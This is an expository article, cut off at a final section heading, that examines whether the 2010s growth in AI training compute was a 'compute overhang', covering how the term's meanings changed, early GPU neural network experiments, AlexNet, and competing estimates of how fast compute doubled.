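# The 2010s growth in deep learning compute as a disputed case of compute overhang

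## What a compute overhang is and which episode is meant

A compute overhang is a situation in which available hardware could support much more capable artificial intelligence (AI) than anyone is building or running. It is also called a "hardware overhang" or, in older texts, a "computing overhang". The usual historical example is the 2010s. In 2012 a neural network named AlexNet won an image recognition contest after training on two graphics cards made for video games, and over the next six years or so the computing power used to train the largest AI models grew about 300,000-fold. People who cite the episode take it as evidence that the hardware had been ready for some time and that AI advanced quickly once researchers began to use it. Others doubt that the hardware was that ready, or credit better algorithms with much of the gain. The same reasoning supports a common objection to pausing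 AI development today, which is that chips would keep improving during the pause and AI would jump ahead afterward.

### Training and what it costs

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, a computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this millions of times. Nearly all the work is adding and multiplying decimal numbers, and each addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation (FLOP). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) compares this total to a distance, which takes more or less time to cover depending on the vehicle. By convention, the total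 excludes trial runs before the final training run.

AlexNet makes a convenient worked case, because OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) contains the sum. The training set held 1.2 million images, the network went through it 90 times, and one image took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps. Each step counts as two FLOP, and the backward pass roughly triples the bill:

1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

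As a check, OpenAI's researchers multiplied the two cards' rated speed by five and a half days of running time, assumed the cards worked at a third of that speed, and got nearly the same number.

Using a trained model takes far less compute than training it, because an answer needs one pass through the network, while training needs many passes over a huge set of examples. A laboratory that has just trained a large model therefore tends to own enough hardware to run many copies of it. Much of the early thinking about overhangs starts from that fact.

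AlexNet was trained on GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed them to draw video game scenes, which takes arithmetic similar to that of neural networks. How much compute a researcher can get depends on the budget and on price-performance, the FLOP per second that a dollar of hardware buys. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) separates the two with a thought experiment about training a present-day model, at around 10²⁶ FLOP, on the machines of 1946. It concludes that early AI researchers lacked efficient hardware and that a bigger budget would not have made up for this. Their situation was therefore not a compute overhang.

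Extra hardware is an overhang only if using it would improve results. A scaling law estimates the improvement with a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its compute, size or data. The best-known curves, from 2020 work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that Gwern Branwen reproduces in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), have roughly the form error = a × C⁻ᵇ, where C is training compute and a and b are constants estimated from experiments. If b = 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by about 0.89. Researchers in 2012 had no such curves for the models that came later, which is one reason it is hard to say what they should have known.

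### How the term acquired its meanings

The phrase predates AlexNet and comes from speculation about what would follow the first human-level AI. In October 2010 Anders Sandberg published *Why early singularities are softer*, a write-up of a talk he had given with Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They asked whether hardware or software was holding back human-level AI. If hardware is the limit, the first such system will need close to the most powerful machine its makers can afford, leaving little computing power for further copies. If software is the limit, hardware will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the right idea. By the time they find it, their machines will far exceed what one human-level AI needs, so they can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions. Sandberg called that surplus a "hardware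 overhang". He and Shulman concluded that a late breakthrough would be abrupt and an early one gentler.

Their talk also considered how much AI had gained from better hardware up to then, a question that has since become central to the argument about the 2010s. They found the link weak in many domains, though real in chess, text processing and computer vision, and they thought that software often produced the bigger jumps.

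Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used "computing overhang" for the same idea in their 2012 essay *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it again in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), where the surplus lets AIs spread across the world's computers until they outnumber people, and perhaps think thousands or millions of times faster. The research group AI Impacts later published a reference entry, *Hardware overhang* (2018), where the term means that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them arrives, so one such system is soon followed by many. If the software instead arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful systems are expensive and stay rare. All of these accounts concern the hardware for running an AI, not the compute needed to train one.

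The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, instead emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently. It gives the example of a production planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. Because this definition of overhang is mostly about algorithms, it makes the dispute over whether hardware or algorithms drove progress in the 2010s hard to state.

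By March 2023 the term covered so many ideas that Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Taboo “compute overhang”*, advised people to avoid it or define it at every use. He had asked some friends what it meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a claim about sufficient hardware is meaningful only relative to some level of algorithms. The same objection applies to the claim that the hardware of 2012 could have supported much better AI, unless the claim specifies the methods. As a standard definition, Stein-Perlman suggested that an overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. One reader replied with seven other things they used the word for, including the gap between the compute needed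 to build an advanced AI and the compute needed to run it.

A definition close to Stein-Perlman's candidate has since become more common, at least in debates about slowing AI down. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) defines an overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, especially by raising training compute. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) illustrates the worry with an imaginary five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so when it ends developers can train with far more compute than before. A reader's comment on AI Impacts' blog noted that the older meaning, in which running a model takes little compute, had become less common. The shift makes sense, since the proposals for a pause would mostly restrict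 training.

### Three senses and an invented example

Three of these meanings matter for the 2010s. *Overhang as unused hardware* means that suitable chips exist but the field is not yet using them for the method that would benefit from them. *Overhang as room to scale* means that the largest training runs could quickly become much larger if someone spent more. *Overhang as many copies* means that enough hardware exists to run many copies of a powerful AI system as soon as someone builds one.

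An invented field of research shows the difference between unused hardware and room to scale. Its largest training run uses ten ordinary processors, each costing $1,000 and performing 10¹¹ FLOP per second, for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The run therefore uses 10¹⁸ FLOP on $10,000 of hardware. Consumer graphics chips are already on sale for $1,000 each and perform 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second on this kind of arithmetic. If the researchers switched to these chips, they would get 20 times the training compute for the same money, and that factor of 20 is the unused hardware. If one laboratory could spend $1 million, it would get 100 times the compute with either chip, and that factor of 100 is the room to scale. A laboratory that did both would reach 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, 2,000 times the old record.

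Either factor can be absent without the other. A field that had already moved to graphics chips but still spent $10,000 could gain the factor of 100 by spending more, but it would already have the factor of 20 from changing chips. If a field had already spent $1 million on ordinary processors, only the factor of 20 would remain.

Neither number determines how many copies of the finished model could run. The laboratory owns 1,000 graphics chips after its big training run. If one copy needs a single chip to work at a person's pace, the laboratory can run a thousand copies as soon as training ends, and the chips in other people's game machines could run many more. If one copy needs all 1,000 chips, the laboratory can run only one. The number of copies also matters only when the model is powerful, since more copies of a program that sorts photographs would only sort more photographs.

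### Which episode, and which sense

The episode is the compute ramp, the growth in compute used for the largest training runs from 2012, when AlexNet appeared, until about 2018. AlexNet is the usual starting point, and OpenAI's analysis did the most to establish these dates. In it, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez plotted training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. They did not use the word "overhang".

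The end point is a little arbitrary but defensible. Heim extended the data to mid-2021 and found only three systems that had used more training compute than AlphaGo Zero, so growth in record training compute did slow after the period Amodei and Hernandez covered. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) divides the history differently, starting a separate era in late 2015, when companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute.

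Some writers apply the word to later events, such as GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones argued from the budgets of large technology companies that projects 100 times the size of GPT-3 were within reach. Branwen made a similar point that year, writing that GPT-3 was expensive by the standards of machine learning but cheap by those of government or commerce. GPT-3 had not used an extraordinary amount of compute. Branwen put it at only twice AlphaGo Zero's. This is consistent with a figure from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that one of the largest models of 2020 took 600,000 times the compute of the 2012 model that popularised deep learning. For Jones and Branwen, the overhang was the unspent money that could pay for models larger than GPT-3.

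The other episode is the build-out of AI hardware after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman writes that manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and that chip factories could easily switch to new designs. The world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. Newman's use of "overhang" starts from unused hardware but is broader. Much of the overhang he describes was capacity to make chips, and he also includes the untapped potential of digital text and computerised office work. The "crunch" in his title is the shortage that followed. By the second quarter of 2026, demand was outrunning supply, and rents for four-year-old AI chips, which had been falling, were rising steeply.

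Proponents describe the 2010s case as an overhang in two senses, unused hardware and room to scale. As evidence of unused hardware, they can point to the six years between Nvidia's 2006 announcement of a software platform that opened its graphics chips to other kinds of work and the appearance of AlexNet. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts the announcement by Nvidia, the leading GPU maker. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) puts the delay at decades if it is counted from the invention of the training method. As evidence of room to scale, proponents can point out that AlexNet was trained on two GPUs, while training runs a few years later used hundreds of chips.

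The 2010s growth in compute does not fit the many-copies sense of overhang, because nobody in those years finished a powerful general system and suddenly ran many copies of it. According to OpenAI's analysis, most neural network compute in 2018 went to running models rather than training them. But these were narrow systems, and a company that ran more of them got more of one service. The growth is therefore not a direct test of the scenario that worried Sandberg and Muehlhauser.

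Whether researchers in the years after 2012 were using less hardware than was available depends partly on what counts as available. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, the Computer History Museum's account of AlexNet's origins, neural networks needed very large sets of training data from the web as well as GPUs. OpenAI's analysis describes the means to train on many GPUs at once as uncommon until about 2014. The gap therefore looks wide and lasts for years if only chips are counted, but it is narrower if researchers also needed the data and software to use them.

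Results improved as training runs grew, but researchers were also changing their algorithms, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from closing the gap. Even if hardware had stood idle, as in the overhang account, putting it to use may have contributed less to the decade's progress than the new methods did. The new methods may also have improved results only because the hardware was there to run them at scale, in which case there may be no clear way to divide the credit.

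## Hardware and methods before and after AlexNet

The claim that hardware lay unused before 2012 is based on the six years between Nvidia opening its graphics chips to other uses and AlexNet's win. During those years, a handful of research groups trained neural networks on gaming cards. Their papers leave little doubt that the cards were fast, but also suggest that much of the extra speed made little difference on the small datasets most researchers used.

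### CUDA, 2006

A few researchers ran neural networks on graphics cards before Nvidia made it practical. Until 2007, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010), a programmer who wanted a GPU to do anything but draw had to restate the calculation as a series of drawing operations. Such programs were hard to write and debug. Some groups still managed it for small networks around 2005, with modest speed-ups. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the 2010 paper, lists an attempt from 2004 in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014).

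CUDA (Compute Unified Device Architecture) let people write GPU programs in a version of the C programming language. NVIDIA (2006) announced it on 8 November 2006 and promised calculations "up to 100 times faster than traditional approaches". The first cards with the new chips cost $599 and $449, and the company expected hardcore gamers to buy them first, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006). NVIDIA (2007) released a public test version of the programming tools in February and suggested using them for oil and gas exploration, bioscience and financial modelling. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not have neural networks particularly in mind.

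Demand for CUDA was poor. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, according to Understanding AI. Nvidia's share price had dropped by 70 per cent by the end of 2008, though most shares did badly that year. Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto professor who later supervised AlexNet, was an early enthusiast. His group used CUDA to train a speech recognition network in 2009, and he told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, though the company refused his request for a free one.

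Anyone could buy the chips for a few hundred dollars, but most of the people who would later depend on them were not interested. A chip maker's promise of a hundredfold speed-up does not show whether they were missing much.

### Stanford, 2009

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), at Stanford University, measured the speed-up in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. They compared a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small processing cores and 1 GB of memory, with a dual-core 3.16 GHz processor running highly optimised code. Most of their tests used deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Each layer learns patterns in the output of the layer below.

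The GPU's advantage over the dual-core processor depended on the size of the network. The GPU was 13 times faster on the smallest network tested and 73 times faster on the largest, which had 45 million weights. Training the largest network on a million examples took 29 minutes on the GPU instead of nearly 35 hours. The gain was about tenfold for a design in which each unit connects only to a small patch of the image, because the work consisted of many small matrix multiplications rather than a few big ones.

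Reaching these speeds required redesigning the training program. In one test, multiplying two 1000 × 1000 matrices on the card took about 20 milliseconds, of which 0.5 per cent was spent on arithmetic and the rest on moving data between the computer's main memory and the card's own. A program that sent the card one matrix multiplication at a time would therefore have reached only a small fraction of the card's speed. Raina and colleagues kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches.

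The Stanford group could now train a deep belief network with about 100 million weights in around a day, which would previously have taken several weeks. The networks they found in earlier papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. They expected bigger models to perform much better, by analogy with language processing, where simple models trained on far more text had beaten sophisticated ones. But they reported only speed and size, and did not test whether the large network was better at any task. Their paper is good evidence that a card of a kind already found in many desktop computers could multiply a researcher's computing power by ten or more, but it does not show how much the extra power would have improved results.

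### Lugano, 2010 and 2011

In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano, Switzerland, measured accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. They trained plain networks without the specialised structure of the best competing systems. They used backpropagation, a method known since the 1980s that works backwards from the network's error. A GTX 280 graphics card made the main training steps 40 times faster, and the largest network, with 12 million weights, took 114.5 hours to train. Without that speedup, the same run would have taken about six months, which partly explains why nobody had published one.

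The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, beating the previous record of 39. It did so with an old and simple method, but on a benchmark with almost no room left for improvement. The result depended on altered training images as well as hardware. On every pass through the training set, the program slightly rotated, stretched and distorted each digit, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Without these variations, its 12 million weights would have been trained on only 60,000 images.

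In January 2011 the group reported more ambitious tests in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011). They trained convolutional networks, which slide small sets of weights called filters across an image so that the same weights apply at every position. Their computer held two GTX 480 cards and two GTX 580s, the model that AlexNet would use the following year. The GPU program ran 10 to 60 times faster than an optimised program on an ordinary processor, with the biggest gain again on the biggest networks. One pass through NORB, a dataset of paired photographs of three-dimensional objects, took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours without one. Speed-ups varied a good deal with the network and the quality of the code. The GPU program in *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks* was only 2 to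 24 times faster than its counterpart on an ordinary processor.

The Lugano networks lowered the record error on NORB from 2.87 to 2.53 per cent, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each, from 20.40 to 19.51 per cent. The CIFAR-10 experiments are particularly useful because Cireşan and colleagues reported both error and training time for networks of increasing size. They also compared networks trained on the original photographs with networks trained on copies shifted by up to 5 per cent.

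| Shifted images? | Filters' outputs ("maps") per layer | Test error | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 100 | 28.87% | 93 |
| Yes | 100 | 20.26% | 111 |
| Yes | 200 | 19.90% | 248 |
| Yes | 300 | 19.51% | 532 |
| Yes | 400 | 19.54% | 875 |

Shifting the images took almost no extra computing time and removed more than eight percentage points of error. Then making the network four times wider took nearly eight times the computing time and removed less than one point, with no further reduction from the last increase in width. On this dataset the researchers had more computing power than they could use. They acknowledged this in their conclusion, calling these networks the best image recognisers available "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size".

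The same pages report that replacing a GTX 285 with a GTX 480 made the program two to three times faster. The newer cards also had a cache, a small fast memory on the chip, which spared the programmers much of the hand-tuning that older models had needed. The hardware available in 2011 was faster and easier to program than the hardware available when CUDA launched, which complicates the idea that a suitable chip had been available since 2006.

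Later in 2011 the group's networks won a traffic sign recognition contest in San Jose, California. People who took the same test got 1.19 per cent of the signs wrong. According to Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), the winning system made half as many errors as the human subjects and a sixth as many as the best method that did not use neural networks. According to the Computer History Museum, the Lugano team won four image recognition contests that year, but these results, on small datasets, did not change the field of computer vision.

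### AlexNet, 2012

By then a much larger dataset existed. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who began the project at Princeton and continued it at Stanford, published ImageNet in 2009. By that autumn it had 8.9 million labelled photographs in about 10,000 categories, and by autumn 2011 it had 15 million in about 22,000. She and her student Jia Deng had calculated that student assistants would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images, but hiring people online for small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk cut that to two. To attract interest, Li started an annual contest in 2010 on a subset with 1,000 categories. The winners in 2010 and 2011 both used support vector machines, a method then favoured over neural networks, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result. Li wondered whether the dataset was too much for the algorithms of the day.

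AlexNet was developed at the University of Toronto. Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student of Hinton's, believed neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded his fellow student Alex Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written CUDA code for convolutional networks and used it on CIFAR-10. He extended the code to run on more than one GPU and trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. He then spent about a year adjusting and retraining it.

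In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) describe a network with 60 million weights. They trained it on 1.2 million images for five to six days, using two GTX 580 cards with 3 GB of memory each. The ImageNet contest's main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. Their winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

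The 15.3 per cent error rate came from an ensemble, which averaged the predictions of seven networks. A single network scored 18.2 per cent, and an average of five similar networks scored 16.4. The winning entry added two more networks, which the team had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images and then adapted to the contest. AlexNet is usually described as one network trained for under a week on 1.2 million images, but that network had the 18.2 per cent error rate, and the winning entry needed considerably more data and computing. This doesn't change the comparison with the runner-up much, since that entry also averaged several classifiers and a single network would still have won by eight points.

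Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no speed-up over an ordinary processor, but one can estimate it. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of an online textbook, rates a GTX 580 at about 1.6 trillion FLOP per second and a quad-core processor of the time at about 0.2 trillion. Its figure for the training run is 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a little above OpenAI's. At full rated speed the processor would need

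6.5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (0.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 38 days.

At their rated speed, the two cards would have needed a little over two days. They took five to six, so they ran at less than half that speed. If the processor had reached the same fraction of its own rating, the run would have taken about three months. This implies that the pair of cards was roughly 16 times faster, which is hard to reconcile with the "hundreds of times" in Understanding AI's account but within the range the Lugano group had measured. A three-month run would have been slow but possible. The cards mainly made it practical to spend a year on trial and error, with a new result every week.

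"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" states that the size of the network, even on two GPUs, was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long the researchers were willing to wait for training. They split the network because it did not fit on one GPU, and the split relied on the ability of GPUs of the time to read and write each other's memory directly. They also needed recently developed methods, chiefly a simpler formula for the output of each unit, which made training several times faster, and dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in some layers during training so that the network does not merely memorise its training images.

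The delay between suitable hardware and AlexNet seems closer to two or three years than to six. The 2012 contest came six years after the CUDA announcement but only three years after the publication of ImageNet. The Lugano group was already training on GTX 580s by January 2011, less than two years before the contest, and Krizhevsky spent about one of those years on the work itself. An attempt in 2009 would have had some chance of success, but with an inferior result. The Lugano timings suggest that training on the older generation of cards would have taken two weeks or more. A GTX 280 also had only a third of the memory of a GTX 580, so the team would have had to spread the network over about six cards or shrink it. They would also have lacked dropout and the other newer methods.

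### Sixteen thousand processor cores or twelve graphics cards

In the summer of 2012, a few months before AlexNet's win, the best-known large neural network used no graphics cards. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion weights at Google for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. The training data were unlabelled single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The researchers then tested whether individual units responded to particular kinds of object. The output of the best unit for faces separated photographs with a face from those without one 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face". Another unit responded to cat faces, and the system became known as the "cat" network. After further training with labels, it identified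 15.8 per cent of images correctly among about 20,000 ImageNet categories, a 70 per cent relative improvement on the previous best.

Le and colleagues thought earlier networks had learned only simple features such as edges partly because long training times led researchers to shrink their models and datasets. They did not explain why they chose ordinary processors over GPUs, but they knew about GPUs, since Andrew Ng co-wrote both this paper and the 2009 one on GPUs.

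Ng and another group of colleagues repeated the experiment on graphics cards the next year (Coates, Huval et al., 2013, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*). They trained a similar network, with 1.8 billion weights, in a couple of days on three machines with four GTX 680 gaming cards each. Google's experiment had used a thousand machines. Their best face unit scored 88.2 per cent on a test that they had weighted to match Google's.

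This looks like the clearest case of unused hardware in the record, since one of the richest companies in computing had used more than 300 times as many machines as the job needed. But Coates and colleagues described engineering obstacles to doing the job with fewer machines. A card with 1 GB of memory holds about 250 million weights, so a billion-weight neural network has to run on several cards that constantly exchange results. A GPU could compute an update for those 250 million weights in milliseconds, but copying them to another machine over an ordinary office network took at least eight seconds, so the team bought InfiniBand, a much faster kind of connection. Their first GPU code reached only 300 billion FLOP per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. To do better, they changed the structure of the neural network so that groups of units shared the same patch of the image. One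 member of the team worked at Nvidia, and this sort of engineering was harder to obtain than the cards, which were cheap and available to everyone.

Coates and colleagues then used all 16 of their machines to train a network with 11 billion weights, which took about three days. It did worse than the network with a sixth as many weights. Its best face unit scored 86.5 per cent, and scores fell from 73.0 to 69.4 for cats and from 80.2 to 74.5 for upper bodies. They called this surprising and wrote that networks of this size might need new algorithms. Unlike AlexNet, the network was trained without labels, so nothing in its training specifically favoured what the test measured. In 2013 the hardware could train larger networks with this method, but nobody yet knew how to make the extra size improve the results.

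### What the participants credited

Several participants have said that hardware mattered most. In their 2012 paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". In a prologue to a 2017 reprint, they wrote that deep networks had failed in the 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation, and that many researchers had wrongly blamed the training method.

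Schmidhuber's group went further, concluding in the 2010 digit paper that "ongoing hardware progress may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though it added that the future belonged to a combination of the two. In his 2014 survey, Schmidhuber wrote that the GPU-trained networks winning contests were "not a breakthrough in the scientific sense", because their ingredients were old. He had a stake in this claim, since older methods mean more credit for early researchers, and he dates his own first deep learning system to 1991. Andrej Karpathy, a computer vision researcher who later rebuilt a 1989 network with modern methods, credits computing infrastructure. Patrick Winston, a veteran AI researcher outside the neural network camp, told Wenz (2017), in *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, that there were "no impressive results until computers grew up".

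AlexNet has the same general design as the digit-reading networks that Yann LeCun built in the 1990s, but it is much larger. One of those networks had about 60,000 weights, while AlexNet has about 60 million. Dive into Deep Learning calculates that its version of AlexNet does about 2,250 times as much arithmetic per image as the older design. A large part of the difference between a network that read cheques and one that recognised a thousand kinds of object was the computing power available.

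Testimony about data, some of it from the same people, counts against this view. In the epilogue to their reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues shared the credit between the pioneers of convolutional networks and Li's group, and called the dataset "the essential missing ingredient". This recollection is more credible than most because it gives credit to others. Li recalls that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", and that a mentor told her she had taken the idea way too far. The CIFAR-10 figures from Lugano also suggest that data was a constraint, and they date from January 2011, before the outcome was known. Speech recognition is a partial exception, because Hinton's group had its first successes with GPUs there in 2009 without ImageNet or any similar dataset from Li's laboratory. The shortage of data may therefore have been a problem for image recognition more than for neural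 networks in general.

Krizhevsky and colleagues had forecast that waiting for better GPUs would be enough to improve their results. By 2015 the error of the best networks had fallen by a further factor of three, but they later attributed this to more layers and "a host of technical advances" as well as better hardware.

Many computer vision researchers also doubted neural networks. Around the time of AlexNet, the field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Li remembers that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as a "dusty artifact". Veteran researchers in the audience remained unconvinced after Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at a conference in Florence in October 2012, but most of the field switched to neural networks within a year or two.

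Missing data and missing techniques make the overhang smaller, but disbelief in neural networks supports the overhang account. People often list all three as reasons to doubt it. A field that has the chips and the data but doesn't use them because it thinks neural networks are finished has unused hardware. That description seems right to a degree for 2009 to 2012, since the ImageNet contest ran twice with freely available data and the winners both times used other methods. It looks weak for 2006 to 2009. One reader of Understanding AI's history objected more sharply that the conventional wisdom had been correct, because AlexNet's separate components did not work until someone combined them.

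These recollections are weak evidence. Nearly all of them date from after 2012, when the outcome was famous, and most come from people whose approach succeeded. Groups that tried GPUs in 2009, got nothing from them and moved on are missing from these accounts. The speed-up figures also mean less than they seem to. A figure such as 40-fold depends on which processor was chosen for comparison and how well it was programmed, and it measures the speed of arithmetic rather than progress in deep learning.

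The larger difficulty is that no case isolates one cause. AlexNet combined new hardware, a new dataset and new training methods. The Lugano networks changed both the hardware and the supply of images. Nobody at the time trained AlexNet's design on the data of 2008 or the older designs with AlexNet's compute, so the 11-point margin of 2012 reflects several changes together, and participants' recollections cannot establish how much each contributed. Nor did anyone train a large convolutional network on ImageNet in 2009 with the graphics cards then on sale, an experiment that would have shown how much better the field could have done with existing hardware.

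## How fast training compute grew, and why

Nobody ran the experiments that would have separated the effect of AlexNet's hardware from the effects of its data and methods, but the later growth in training compute can be measured. Papers usually describe the network, training set, chips and running time, which is enough to estimate a system's training compute to within a factor of two or three. Several groups have estimated how quickly training compute doubled after 2012, with results ranging from about three to ten months. Most of the disagreement arises because the groups counted different systems.

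### OpenAI's count

The 300,000-fold figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the post in which Amodei and Hernandez calculated AlexNet's training compute. They counted operations when a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise calculated compute from the chips' rated speed and running time.

AlexNet allowed both methods. Counting operations (1.2 million images, 90 passes, about 4.5 billion FLOP per image) gave 470 petaFLOP, a petaFLOP being 10¹⁵ FLOP. The rounded inputs multiply out to slightly more. The other method starts from two GPUs, each rated at 1.58 × 10⁻³ petaFLOP per second, running for five and a half days, or 475,200 seconds:

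2 × 1.58 × 10⁻³ × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 500 petaFLOP

OpenAI published both results for four other systems. The two results differ by about 10 to 50 per cent, which is good agreement for a graph that spans more than five powers of ten.

For larger systems, the post uses the petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlexNet took between 0.005 and 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860, a little over 300,000 times as much. That is about 18 doublings in the 61 months between AlexNet's win in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017, or one every 3.4 months. Amodei and Hernandez got the same rate by fitting a line through all of their roughly fifteen systems.

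OpenAI's "AI and Compute" divided the history into four periods. Before 2012, few researchers used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results it plotted used between one and eight GPUs, because few groups had the means to train on more. Between 2014 and 2016, the large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, each several times faster than AlexNet's, but splitting the training data among more chips brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, researchers found ways around that limit, such as processing far more examples at each step or searching through thousands of candidate networks at once. Google's TPU (tensor processing unit), a chip designed for neural networks, and faster connections between chips also helped.

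In 2019 OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. This roughly matched Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate. The older estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, but that matters little over five decades. Periods of enthusiasm and disappointment about AI barely affected the trend, which suggests that researchers spent about the same amount on each experiment and that compute grew because chips improved.

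The 300,000-fold figure is less reliable than the methods behind it because it compares two single systems. OpenAI counted one AlexNet network, but the entry that won the contest averaged seven, and counting just the five similar ones would cut the rise to about 60,000-fold. AlphaGo Zero is also unusual, because most of the compute for it and its predecessor AlphaGo Master went into simulated games that generated their training data, according to *Training compute of frontier AI models* by the research institute Epoch AI. Apart from AlphaGo Zero, the largest system for which OpenAI published its calculation was a Google translation network, at 79 petaflop/s-days. That is about 14,000 times AlexNet's compute, and it includes a correction factor of about 32 for training data whose size OpenAI knew only roughly.

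The graph also covers only systems that used a lot of compute for their time. OpenAI listed important results that used less, including the first transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days in 2017, only about 15 times AlexNet's total.

### A larger sample and a slower rate

Sevilla and colleagues estimated training compute for 123 systems published since 1952, chosen mainly because they were highly cited, historically important or set a record. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 20 months, which roughly agrees with OpenAI's addendum. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every six months. They treated 16 unusually large systems, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, as a separate group whose compute doubled about every ten months.

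Six months against 3.4 is a large difference over a decade, since it means about fourfold growth per year instead of elevenfold. To find the cause, Sevilla and colleagues repeated their analysis for the period OpenAI had covered:

| Systems counted | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 | Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | 3.7 months |
| 24 ordinary-scale | Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | 4.5 months |
| 7 large-scale | Sept 2015 to Dec 2017 | 3.0 months |
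| All 93 | Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | 5.7 months |

Fitting one trend over OpenAI's dates, with no separate group for the largest systems, nearly reproduces OpenAI's rate. The 2012 to 2017 sample contains only ordinary systems for the first three years and then also seven enormous ones, so a single line has to climb steeply to pass near both. Removing those seven systems or extending the period to 2022 lowers the estimated rate.

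Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations. Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or a few rich companies began a separate line of very large projects in 2015 while everyone else carried on as before. They preferred the second, because a single trend had predicted the years after 2017 badly and because corporate funding had changed so much, but they were not confident in it. They had picked the large systems by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold to match. The 95 per cent interval around the 3.7-month doubling time also runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which is wide enough to include the slower rate. The safest reading is that the very largest runs grew about tenfold a year for five years, while well-known systems in general grew about fourfold a year.

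### The break around 2018

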